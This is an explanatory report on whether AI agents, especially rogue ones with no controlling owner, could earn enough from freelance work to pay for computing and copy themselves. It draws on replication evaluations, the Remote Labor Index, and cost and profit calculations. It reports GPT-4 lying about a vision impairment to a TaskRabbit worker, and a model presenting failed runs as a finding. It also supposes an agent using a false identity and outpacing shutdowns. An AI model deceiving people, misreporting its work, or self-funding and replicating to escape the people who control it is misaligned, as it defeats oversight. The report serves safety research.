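# How much AI agents could earn from legitimate remote work and services

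## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps with tools such as a browser, a code editor and a payment account. Programming, design, writing and security research all have online markets where buyers hire people remotely. If an agent can sell in those markets, it could in principle cover its running costs and spend what is left on more computing power and copies of itself. Whether it could do so in practice, and how fast the money would build up, depends on freelance platforms, prices and payment rules as much as on AI.

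Safety researchers care about the answer because money is one of the ways in which people keep hold of an AI system. Somebody pays for the computers that an agent runs on, and that person can stop paying. A rogue agent, meaning one that acts for itself with no person or company in control of it, has no such sponsor and needs an income. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, wrote down the break-even condition. Over some period, say a week, the agent funds itself if

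expected revenue ≥ model costs + tool costs + server costs + transaction fees + the cost of failed attempts.

The last term is easy to forget. If the agent gets a job wrong and has to redo it, it uses computing time twice and is paid at most once.

Breaking even only keeps an agent running. To multiply, it needs a surplus to pay for new copies, and it needs to start them faster than cloud companies and platforms shut the old ones down. If a tenth of the copies are shut down every month, a hundred copies have to pay for ten replacements each month just to keep their number steady.

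Theft could cover the same bills, but honest work deserves separate attention because defences against cybercrime might never affect an agent that earns its money from ordinary jobs. A victim of theft may report it, whereas a client who receives working code has no reason to complain. Qu and colleagues add that such an agent would only need to make a profit in one narrow field, or at intervals. They also expect that an agent focused on revenue may move into grey markets where those pay better, in which case honest work might supply only the starting capital.

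### Earning money as a test item

The idea entered formal AI testing in March 2023 with GPT-4. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. ARC wrapped GPT-4 in a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC wanted to know whether this program, with a little money and paid access to a language model, could make more money, set up copies and become harder to disrupt. ARC judged it ineffective at this. Barnes described the capability being tested, in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4*, as being able to "autonomously gain resources and evade human oversight".

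In one famous episode from those tests, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. GPT-4 was the client in this exchange, so the episode doesn't show that an agent can earn money. METR's *The TaskRabbit example* makes clear that the researchers also stepped in when the agent got stuck for reasons that seemed trivial to them, so the episode is weak evidence even about an agent's ability to hire.

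By the end of that year, the same team had a name for these abilities, "autonomous replication and adaptation", and 12 tasks to measure them. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) put making money first among the things such an agent would do, with freelance work and cybercrime as examples. They reasoned that growth could compound, because copies that earn money can pay for more copies. However, none of the 12 tasks required an agent to earn money by working. The closest was setting up a Bitcoin wallet. The agents they tested completed only the easiest tasks.

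Later suites followed the same pattern. In OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the tests of "resource acquisition" and related skills included building an authenticated proxy for OpenAI's own service and loading an open-source model through a cloud account. GPT-4o scored 0% over 100 trials, though it completed some of the steps. The UK government's AI Security Institute then built RepliBench, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills that self-replication would need. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 says the tasks include passing "know your customer" checks for financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60%. The institute found models strongest at the early stages, which it summarises as obtaining compute and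 money, but warns that its tasks are simplified versions of real ones.

The choice of tasks is more interesting than those scores, which belong to models that newer ones have long since overtaken. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of AI dangers, lists "making money to fund operations" as a component of autonomous replication, as METR did two years before. But the tasks these documents describe mostly cover what an agent does once it has money or an account. Opening a wallet and renting a server shows that an agent can spend money, but doesn't test whether it can earn any. METR later analysed how much revenue rogue agents might bring in, but such an estimate needs facts about labour markets that a task suite does not supply.

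### How one freelance job runs

Suppose a small shop wants a script to merge its stock lists and is willing to pay $200. It posts the job on Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, and sellers respond with proposals. Sellers bid using tokens called Connects, and basic members get only ten free each month, according to NerdWallet. On Fiverr, a rival marketplace, sellers advertise their services and wait for clients to find them.

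The shop picks a seller, and the two agree on a scope and a fixed price. Before work starts, the shop pays the money into escrow, where a third party or a program holds the client's money until the client accepts the work. On Upwork, the third party is the platform. According to Upwork's *What happens to the money I deposit for future milestone payments?*, the client can fund the full contract or only the first milestone, with a minimum of $5. A seller who starts before the client has funded the milestone risks not being paid, since Upwork will not help recover that payment later.

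The seller then has to deliver the script by pressing a submit button on the contract page, because emailing it is not enough, according to Upwork's *How payments for milestones and fixed-price contracts work*. Submitting starts a 14-day review period, and the shop then has four choices.

- It can approve the work and release all of the money, part of it, or more than the agreed sum.
- It can request changes, and the 14 days begin again when the seller resubmits.
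- It can ask for a refund, which the seller has seven days to accept or dispute.
- It can do nothing, in which case the money goes to the seller automatically.

Upwork offers help in a dispute if the client funded the milestone, the seller used the submit button and the work matches the description. Even then, it does not guarantee payment.

Once the client approves the work or the 14 days run out, Upwork holds the money for five more days to guard against fraud and reversed card payments. Upwork says it charges freelancers between 0% and 15% of the contract. On the stock-list job that is at most $30, so the seller keeps at least $170. Fiverr takes 20%, according to NerdWallet. The seller can then withdraw the rest to a payout account, which is the bank, payment-service or crypto account where a platform sends a seller's earnings. The shop can close the contract and leave feedback, which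 the next client will look at when choosing between proposals.

If the client never responds, the money becomes available about 19 days after submission. That delay matters for an agent without savings, because it has to pay for the computing behind this job and all its unsuccessful bids before it receives any income. The seller also needs two things that good code can't provide, a profile that a stranger will trust at the start and an account that can receive money at the end.

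### What counts as legitimate income

Legitimate income is money from a buyer who receives the work or service they paid for, whether or not they know an AI did it. This excludes ransom payments and the fee for a script with a hidden back door, because the buyer did not pay for a back door. It also excludes payment for code that passes the client's tests by a trick but fails in use.

Much turns on who stands behind the sale, and there are three cases to keep apart.

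In an open sale, a person or company owns the agent and sells its work as AI work, with no false claims about the seller. The owner signs the contract, pays the tax and collects the money. The agent gains only what its owner chooses to spend on it, and the owner can switch it off.

In a sale under a person's name, a real freelancer holds the account and an AI does some or all of the work, perhaps without the client's knowledge. The client might object to this, but the platform can verify the freelancer's passport, and there is a person who can be held responsible for bad work.

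A rogue agent has no person behind it, so it may have to use a false identity on platforms that require a name and an identity document, even if its work is entirely honest. Qu and colleagues describe the same problem in banking, where agents have no identity as natural persons and so would rely on crypto wallets, which anyone with the key can control. The difference between an owned agent and a rogue one can be small. Qu and colleagues imagine a developer who launches self-copying agents and shares a single wallet with them. The developer still controls these agents because emptying the wallet would cut off their funds. If each copy keeps its own wallet and the developer walks away, nobody controls the agents, even though they may continue to pursue the developer's goal.

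Suppose a rogue agent takes the stock-list job as "Daniel Reyes", an invented freelancer. The script works and the shop uses it for years. The $170 is legitimate income by the definition above.

The agent lied to the shop and to the platform, and the shop might have refused had it known. The definition still doesn't require a true identity, because then a rogue agent could never have legitimate income, whatever it delivered, and the wording would settle a question about markets. It is better to treat the false name as an obstacle to getting paid and ask how hard it is to overcome. A sale can meet the definition and still break a platform's rules or the law.

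Work done under a false name can fall outside the definition. If the shop had hired a chartered accountant to sign its accounts, a real accountant's signature would have been part of the purchase, and Reyes could not have supplied one. Nor could an agent supply text that no AI has touched to a client who pays extra for it. If the agent opened the account with a living person's passport, the shop still got its script, but the agent stole that person's identity.

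Recourse is the hardest part to classify. A small part of what people pay a freelancer for is having someone to pursue if things go wrong. Qu and colleagues note that legal systems do not treat AI software as a legal actor and instead assign liability to its developers, deployers or operators. The shop may be unable to reach any such person behind Reyes, and escrow gives it little protection once the money is released. The definition is therefore somewhat generous to the rogue agent, because it counts the full price as earned even though the shop received slightly less than a human seller would have provided.

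### Six conditions

The claim that an agent could support itself and grow on legitimate income is really six claims.

1. It can do the work. Clients must accept what it delivers. One measure is the automation rate, the share of test projects in which human judges find the AI's work at least as good as the paid professional's; the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, is built around it.
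2. It can win the work. The win rate is the share of applications or bids that lead to a contract, and a capable newcomer with no feedback may still have a poor one.
3. It can collect the money. That means getting through identity verification, the checks that tie an account to a real person or company, and holding a payout account that stays open.
4. It can multiply. Copying a model takes little more than hardware. Copying a verified account with good reviews is a different problem.
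5. There is enough demand. Buyers have to want the kinds of work that agents do well, in quantities that matter next to the price of computing power.
6. The margin lasts. Net income is what remains of the payments after platform fees, computing costs and refunds. It shrinks if the shop can get the same script from a public AI product for a few cents.

An agent that cannot do the work, win it or collect payment earns nothing, however well it meets the other conditions. Difficulty running more copies, weak demand or thin margins can limit or reduce its income without eliminating it. The conditions also interfere with one another, because a thousand copies bidding on the same jobs lower both the price and their own win rate.

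Evidence about one kind of seller applies only partly to another. Sales by a company that openly sells AI work can show that agents are able to do the work and that buyers want it, but not that a rogue agent would pass an identity check, because the company has a bank account and a tax number from the start. A freelancer who secretly passes off AI work as his own is a closer comparison, since his clients believe they are hiring a human, but he also has a real passport. For a rogue agent, the third condition has to be tested separately, and so does the fourth, because every additional account raises the identity problem again.

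## How much freelance work agents can complete

In early 2025, a team at OpenAI tested AI models on more than 1,400 freelance programming tasks from Upwork, for which clients had paid $1 million in total (Miserendino, Wang and colleagues, *SWE-Lancer*, 2025). Some tasks required the model to write code, for anything from a $50 bug fix to a $32,000 feature, and automatic tests checked the code by operating the app as a user would. The other tasks required the model to choose between freelancers' competing proposals, as an engineering manager would. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 26.2% of the coding tasks in the public part of the set.

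Those tasks all came from one company's software project. Much freelance work produces drawings, videos, building plans or audio, and no automatic test can determine whether a client would accept, for example, a logo.

### What the Remote Labor Index measures

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index to cover that wider market. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, each with a written brief, input files and the work a professional delivered. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one, as a 3D model and photorealistic images. Another supplied a scanned floor plan, site photos and measurements, and wanted furniture layouts and three bathroom designs. Other projects include a one-minute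 animated advertisement for a tree-care company, a browser game about merging falling objects and an interactive map of world happiness scores.

The researchers recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, who had completed an average of 89 jobs there, and bought samples of their past work for about $41 each. They collected 550 projects this way and discarded more than half, for reasons such as missing files or results a judge could not have opened. They added a few dozen more from commissions and work they found online. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work.

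By the freelancers' own figures, the average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. A few very large projects, of up to 450 hours or $22,500, raise those averages. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, the same price as the stock-list script in the previous section. Together the projects took more than 6,000 hours and cost $143,991. The average time is close to what Mazeika and colleagues found in a separate sample of 275 completed Upwork jobs.

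Three judges independently compared the agent's files with the professional's. Each chose one of three verdicts: a reasonable client would reject the agent's work, would accept it, or would accept it and it was better than the professional's. The majority decided, and projects with either of the last two verdicts counted towards the automation rate. If the professional's version had small flaws, the judges had to forgive similar ones in the agent's. They had up to 20 minutes per project and took 11.4 on average.

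The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but nearly every project failed in 2025, and two judges who each rejected 97% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' other checks are more reassuring. They re-examined every project the judges had passed, and they reviewed 50 others by hand and found none that the judges had failed by mistake.

The index excludes much of the work an agent might sell. Mazeika and colleagues dropped categories that require contact with the client or a team, such as tutoring and project management. They dropped search-engine optimisation because its results take time to show, and desktop software because a judge can't view it in a browser. They also dropped content writing, on the grounds that AI could already do many of those projects. An agent that picked its own jobs would favour such work, so agents could have work to sell even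 with a low score on the index.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In the first round, published in October 2025, most agents had only about an hour per project. Their computing cost $2.34 on average and always less than $30, and they were told not to ask questions. The best, a commercial agent called Manus, passed six projects (2.5%), worth $1,720 in total. Judges marked 45.6% of deliverables as poor in quality, 35.7% as incomplete and 17.6% as having corrupted files. Some videos ran for eight seconds instead of the required eight minutes.

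By February 2026 the top score had risen slightly, to 4.17%. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a larger increase, with three newer models and much better tools. Each agent now had a full Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs for 3D design, drawing, video, sound and documents, which it could operate by mouse and keyboard. It had up to 24 hours per project and a high-end graphics processor when needed. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Claude Fable 5, which costs more to run.

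The team also added a critic agent, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots, checks them against the brief and criticizes the work as a demanding client would. The worker agent then revises until the critic accepts the work or the budget runs out.

| Published | Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects passed, of 240 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
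| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

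The last column shows each percentage as a whole number of projects. The table's 15.8% for Fable 5 is the Center for AI Safety's figure, which also appears in Scale Labs' public ranking, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* both give 16.1%, a difference of less than one project.

It is hard to say how much of July's rise came from better models and how much from the improved setup. The Center for AI Safety reports that the critic improved results, but doesn't give scores for the same model with and without it. More time and software probably weren't enough by themselves. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the team had already extended the time limit and installed more programs before it tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored only about 4%.

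The November scores come from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for that model. Its table doesn't include the judges' names or the budget per project. All four scores fit a whole number of successes out of 240, but they would not all fit a test on only the ten public projects or only the 230 private ones, so whoever ran the agents seems to have had the complete set. Scale Labs, the research arm of Scale AI, runs the human judging for the index and very likely judged this work too.

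There is no comparable evidence about Fable 5.2's budget. If it was several times the $150 that Fable 5 was allowed, part of the rise from 15.8% to 41.3% may come from the larger budget rather than greater skill. The budget matters a lot for an agent that has to cover its costs from its earnings, because half of the projects pay $200 or less.

With only 240 projects, luck could move a score of 41% by about six points either way and a score near 20% by about five. The ranking among Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 therefore means little, but Fable 5.2's lead is much too large to be luck. Current models may be able to score even higher. Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 on the index at its "high" effort setting, although it used a higher setting on a coding test, and the comparison leaves out OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

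A score of 41.3% is also an average over very different kinds of work. Mazeika and colleagues reported that agents' few successes in 2025 were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and code for interactive charts. An agent that bid only in its strong fields would deliver acceptable work at a higher rate than its average, provided it could tell in advance which jobs it would do well.

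### Why people still do the judging

That proviso matters because AI models have been poor judges of this work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, an agent that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The team adjusted the judge on four earlier agents until it passed about the same share of their projects as people had (3.3%). The team then tested it on two newer models.

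| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the automated judge | Overestimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can be used to tell which of two models is better, but not to estimate how often a client would accept either model's work.

In the bathroom project, the AI judge missed that GPT-5.5's attractive picture of the new room came from an image generator, not from the 3D model it was meant to show. The 3D model was a misshapen block without surfaces or colours. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program and look around in it. The Center for AI Safety points out that agents are weakest at using professional software in this way, so an AI judge shares the weaknesses of the AI worker. Agents have become better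 at using computers since July, and a judge built on a November model might do better.

An agent with no person behind it must decide by itself when a job is ready to submit. The critic in the July set-up was also an AI, and if it is as lenient as the automated judge was, the agent will submit a lot of work that clients send back.

Some clients will also be lenient. A busy one might approve and pay for the bathroom picture without opening the model. That payment is not legitimate income by the definition used here, because the client paid for a design and received a picture of one that doesn't exist. The automation rate can therefore be lower than the share of jobs clients would pay for.

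### Longer jobs were not harder

The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the professionals and found that each model's success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Researchers often sum up a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete reliably. This measure implies that success falls as tasks get longer. If that had been true of these projects, agents would have had to stick to small, cheap jobs.

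The reason seems to be that the link between how long a task takes a person and how hard it is for a model varies by field. A skilled person can quickly transcribe a piece of music or playtest a live game, but models couldn't do either. A digital illustration or a program may take a person hours, but a model can finish it in minutes. When a test mixes such fields, task length stops predicting difficulty. The Center accepts that longer tasks are harder within coding, so an agent that sells only software may still be limited in the length of the tasks it can complete.

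This is good news for a would-be seller because longer projects tend to pay more. Across the index, price and hours have a correlation of 0.785 on logarithmic scales. But GPT-5.5 passed only 15 projects and Fable 5 only 38, so each group has only a handful of successes, too few to draw conclusions from the slight rise.

### Easier jobs give much higher scores

In November 2025, Upwork tested agents on more than 300 real jobs from its platform for its Human+Agent Productivity Index. It chose simple, clearly described jobs with a fixed price under $500, which agents had a reasonable chance of completing. Such jobs account for less than 6% of the platform's gross services volume, the total that clients spend there.

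Agents did far better on these jobs. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64% of the data science and analytics jobs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 17% of the sales and marketing jobs. When expert freelancers reviewed the work and told the agents what to fix, Claude's rate rose to 93% and Gemini's to 31%.

At about the same time, a slightly newer Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, passed 2.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. The choice of jobs mattered more than the choice of model. Brand and Burnham found a similar gap in February 2026, when they compared the index with GDPval, OpenAI's test of office tasks from 44 occupations. Human experts rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's on 74% of GDPval tasks, while the top score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks that take people about seven hours and usually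 produce documents or spreadsheets, while the index consists mostly of work on images, video, sound and 3D models.

So agents could do a fair part of the cheap, well-specified work on Upwork a year before Fable 5.2. But a rogue agent couldn't match the results achieved with expert help unless it paid an expert. Otherwise, its only reviewer would be the client, who may not know what is wrong with the work or be willing to explain it three times.

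### Briefs that already contain everything

Every project in the Remote Labor Index comes with complete instructions, because the researchers checked each brief for gaps and asked the freelancer for anything missing. Brand and Burnham, of the research institute Epoch AI, object that this makes benchmark tasks too self-contained. The agent receives one fixed prompt and hands in one set of files. In ordinary work, people find out what is wanted by talking to each other, and they have to know which of a company's many files and habits matter. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would point to agents being useful assistants for isolated tasks, with people spending more of their time planning, delegating and checking.

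The objection is weaker for freelancing than for employment, because a freelancer's job often is an isolated task. Brand and Burnham accept that well-specified briefs are more realistic for freelancing. But most real clients don't have a researcher to fill the gaps in their instructions. The shop that wants its stock lists merged may forget to mention that two suppliers use different codes for the same product. A good freelancer would ask the client about this before starting or after noticing it halfway through, while an agent under the index's original instructions could only guess.

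Epoch AI then tested agents on less tidy work taken from its own staff. For the earlier *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher at Epoch AI picked three tasks that people there had done, and the agents failed all three. A larger test in October 2026, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, used 11 tasks and six models. The tasks ranged from designing graphics and building interactive data tools to writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no human help.

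Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored the results against the criteria they would use to assess a colleague. The leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, but every one of these outputs would have had to be rejected or revised if an employee had submitted it. The criteria that the models missed tended to be the difficult ones.

GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the blanks as an important finding about the models. This mistake would be expensive for a paying client. It is easy to fix once someone notices it, but a client who bought the study because they couldn't do it themselves might never notice.

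The models did better on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates its chart-making. A seller needs only a few tasks like this one if enough people pay for them.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models. Again none met the standard for employees, although Fable 5.2 was by then passing two in five projects on the Remote Labor Index. Eleven tasks from a single research institute are a small sample, and the institute's standards are probably higher than those of a shop that wants a script. But the difference between the two results fits Brand and Burnham's objection, because Epoch's tasks required the models to find the relevant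 context, while the index provides it.

A rogue agent cut off from commercial AI services might have to use an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own hardware. According to Mantell and Stewart, open-weight models struggled even with Epoch's well-defined tasks in the October test, and the July ranking of the Remote Labor Index includes none. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. If the lag in freelance work is similar, a rogue agent using an open-weight model in late 2026 would pass perhaps 5% to 10% of the index's projects, as closed models did between spring and early summer. A rogue agent that was a stolen copy of a leading model would not be limited in this way.

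None of these tests puts an agent through a whole job with a client who changes their mind. Including such a client could lower the scores, because the client may reject work that follows the brief exactly. It could also raise them, because the agent could fix a mistake, such as a misjudged colour or a missing file, and resubmit. The Remote Labor Index counts a project with such a mistake as a failure, whereas a real client might ask for a correction and then pay in full.

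## Profit per job after compute, failures and fees

An agent that passes two projects in five still loses money if the three failures cost it more than the two successes bring in. Suppose it already has a contract. Its expected net income from the attempt is

a × P × (1 − f) − C − R

where a is the chance that the client accepts the work, P is the price, f is the platform's fee as a share of the price, C is the computing cost, and R is the expected cost of refunds and bad reviews. The agent pays C whether or not the client accepts. R leaves out the price of a rejected job, because a already accounts for that. It covers money that a client claws back after paying, computing for a second try, and income that the agent loses later because of a poor rating.

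An agent writing the $200 stock-list script might have an 80% chance of satisfying the shop, pay a 15% fee and spend $3 on computing. With these invented numbers, its expected profit is 0.8 × $200 × 0.85 − $3 = $133, minus R.

An agent that bids for its jobs also pays for all the proposals that lead nowhere. With a win rate of w and a cost of b per bid, its expected net income per bid is

w × (a × P × (1 − f) − C − R) − b.

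If the agent wins one bid in 50 and each bid costs $1, the $133 shrinks to $1.66 per bid.

### The Remote Labor Index as a list of paid jobs

Mazeika and colleagues report an average price of $632.60 per project in the index, but their total of $143,991 divided by 240 projects is about $600, the figure used here. They did not adjust prices for inflation, so the same work would probably cost somewhat more today.

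Manus, the best agent of 2025, passed six projects worth $1,720 in total, about half the $3,600 that six projects at the mean price would have brought in. The six agents in the main comparison had 25 successes worth $5,768, or $231 each. That is close to the median price of $200, so the agents were passing fairly ordinary jobs and missing the few very large ones that pull up the mean. Six projects drawn at random would often miss those too, so this is weak evidence that agents can only do low-priced work.

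Manus would have made $900 before losses from failed jobs, if its computing cost $2.34 per project, the average across the agents. That is $562 for all 240 projects, out of the $1,462 Manus would have kept after a 15% fee. But 234 clients would have received work they couldn't use, and an average loss of $3.85 on each, from refunds, rework or lost future jobs, would erase the profit. A seller with that record would also probably lose its account long before the 240th job.

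The July 2026 agents were better and had much more to spend. The sums for them rest on several assumptions:

- Clients pay the agent what they paid the professional, and the platform keeps 15%.
- The agent already has the contract, so there are no bidding costs.
- Rejected work brings in nothing and does no further harm (R = 0).
- The agent is as likely to pass an expensive project as a cheap one.
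- The budget covers all computing, including the rented desktop and graphics processor.

Claude Opus 4.8 passed 20 of the 240 projects, or 8.3%. Its expected receipts per attempt are 20/240 × $600 × 0.85 = $42.50, so it loses money if it spends more than that per attempt. The table repeats this calculation for two later models, and then again with successes worth $287 each, as Manus's were.

| Model | Projects passed | Break-even spending, $600 per success | Break-even spending, $287 per success | Budget cap |
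| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | $43 | $20 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | $81 | $39 | $150 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | $210 | $101 | $150 (assumed) |

If each agent spent its whole budget on every project, Opus 4.8 would lose $7.50 per attempt and Fable 5 would lose $69. Fable 5.2 would gain $60 at the mean price and lose $49 at the lower price, but these figures assume a budget of $150, and Fable 5.2's real budget may have been quite different.

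Average spending was lower than the caps, though, perhaps much lower, because the Center for AI Safety set them so that not too many projects would reach them. At the mean price, Opus 4.8 breaks even if it spends 85% of its cap on average, and Fable 5 if it spends 54%. The Center was also trying to find out how much the models could do, so it ran them at a high reasoning setting and let them keep revising. An agent working for profit would spend less on a $50 job than on a $5,000 one and give up on projects that were going badly.

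### What the computing costs

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens it reads and $40 per million it writes. An agent rereads its whole job history at every step, but stored text from earlier steps costs only $0.20 per million tokens. If the stock-list script takes 100,000 tokens of new input, 2 million tokens of stored text and 50,000 tokens of output, the bill is $0.80 + $0.40 + $2.00 = $3.20, compared with a payment of $170 after the fee.

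Measured costs for small programming tasks are in the same range. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran Fable 5.1 on tasks in Ruby on Rails, a toolkit for building websites. It succeeded in 58 of 63 runs for $75 in total, or $1.29 per successful run. Costs were higher on CursorBench, a coding benchmark, where *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports $17.32 per task for Fable 5 and $8.23 for Claude Opus 5, with nearly equal scores.

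A lower token price doesn't always make a job cheaper. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though the price of stored text had fallen by 75%. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) uses the firm's later measurements and gives an average of $26.54 and 45 minutes per task for Fable 5.2, while *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* gives only $2.75 per task for Fable 5 on the firm's index. The tasks probably became harder between these measurements, since Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index in November, lower than the 66 that the weaker Fable 5.1 scored in September.

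If Fable 5.2 could do a Remote Labor Index project for $26.54, it would earn about $184 per attempt at the mean price and $74 at the lower price. That cost is optimistic, because many of the projects involve hours of 3D or video work. Profit depends heavily on the actual cost per project, which nobody has published.

Open-weight models are cheaper to run but fail more often. Signal65 (2026), which tests models on office work, still recommends the Chinese model GLM-5.2 over Fable 5.1 for a service desk with well-organised data, because GLM-5.2 does more correct work per dollar. *Fable the End of Moore's Law* (2026) describes programmers who found GLM and another Chinese model, K3, good enough for most of their code and began choosing a model for each task.

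The formula shows when the cheaper model is the better choice. On a $200 job, each percentage point in the chance of acceptance is worth $1.70. If an open-weight model costs a tenth as much as Fable 5.2, it saves $2.88 on the script, so Fable 5.2 is worth its price if it raises the chance of acceptance by two points. On a project where Fable 5.2 would use $150 of computing, the open-weight model saves $135. Fable 5.2 would then need to raise the chance of acceptance by 79 points if the project is priced at $200, or by 26 points if it is priced at $600.

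If open-weight models would pass 5% to 10% of the index, as the previous section roughly estimated, Fable 5.2 is ahead by 31 to 36 points. On these assumptions, Fable 5.2 is the better choice for a $600 project, where it would earn $60 per attempt and an open-weight model would earn $11 to $36. On a $200 project, Fable 5.2 would lose about $80 per attempt, while the open-weight model's result would be between a $6.50 loss and a $2 gain.

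### Taking only the jobs it can do

The figures so far are for an agent that attempts every project. If Opus 4.8 spent its full $50 on each of the 240, it would lose $1,800. If perfect prediction let it attempt only the 20 it would pass, it would earn 20 × ($510 − $50) = $9,200. The same selection would turn Fable 5's loss of $16,620 into a gain of $13,680 and raise Fable 5.2's profit from $14,490 to $35,640.

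Mazeika and colleagues' "autoflation" measure builds in this kind of foresight. It is the fall in the cost of the whole set of projects when the cheapest able worker, human or AI, does each one. If the AI fails, the measure counts only what the professional charged and leaves out the cost of the failed attempt, which a seller would have to pay.

An agent can profit without predicting perfectly which jobs it can do. If Opus 4.8 picked 60 projects, including all 20 that it could do, it would still earn $7,200, because wrongly accepting a job loses $50 while wrongly refusing one gives up $460. The case for taking chances is weaker if bad reviews matter, since the agent would disappoint 40 clients to please 20. It is also weaker when prices are low. On a $200 job, an agent that spends $50 needs a 29% chance that the client will accept its work to break even, and one that spends $150 needs an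 88% chance.

Agents may struggle to predict whether they will succeed at a job, since they are bad at judging finished work. Even if the Center for AI Safety's automated judge approved every good project, only 44% of the Opus 4.8 work it approved would satisfy a client, and only 35% of the GPT-5.5 work. By the time an agent checks finished work, it has also already paid for the computing. The check can only help it avoid a bad review for poor work, and a client who waits for a delivery that never comes may leave a bad review anyway.

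Choosing jobs by type of work is easier, because the agent can rely on its past results. In Upwork's test of simple jobs, Claude Sonnet 4 completed 64% of the data science and analytics jobs. At $200 per job, that is worth $109 per attempt before compute costs. Fable 5.2 is a far stronger model, but its average across the Remote Labor Index would be worth $70 at the same price.

### Simulated labour markets

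Two research groups have built artificial markets where AI agents compete for jobs. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, call theirs AI-Work. In each of 100 rounds, the market lists 16 jobs, and every agent either bids or gives up the round to train a skill. An agent can win up to three jobs per round. Software plays the clients and scores each bid by

rating^0.6 × (bid ÷ budget)^−0.4,

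with some randomness added. Winners receive their full bid however well they do, so bad work costs them only through their rating.

Under the scoring rule, a bad review costs the seller money. To keep the same score after its rating falls by a tenth, a seller has to multiply its price by 0.9^1.5, a cut of about 15%. On $200 jobs, that means earning $30 less per job until the rating recovers, many times the computing cost of a small script. Chiu and colleagues chose the exponents themselves, so real clients may punish a poor rating more or less heavily.

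Eight language models competed with two simple fixed strategies, and most beat both. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, came first by undercutting its competitors. Its winning bids averaged 55% of the client's budget, it won 93% of the time, and it earned $727. GPT-5's winning bids averaged 74% of the budget, and it earned $703 while winning 59% of the time. Dividing earnings by price level suggests that GPT-OSS did roughly 40% more work for 3% more money. AI-Work charges nothing for computing, so the extra work didn't reduce its profit. In a real market it might, although GPT-OSS is also cheap to run.

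Chiu and colleagues then tested whether self-assessment helps by telling GPT-5 agents to compare their actual ability with their rating, consider what their rivals were doing, and plan ahead. These agents won 14.3% of the market, against 9.7% for agents that only reasoned step by step. They also won more of their bids (60% against 44%) at slightly higher prices. When the researchers switched each instruction on and off separately, self-assessment made the largest difference, raising average market share from 10.2% to 14.8%.

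This supports selective bidding, but "skill" in these runs was a hidden number that a program used to generate the quality of the work. The agents inferred that number from their wins and losses and didn't have to predict whether they could do a task such as drawing a floor plan.

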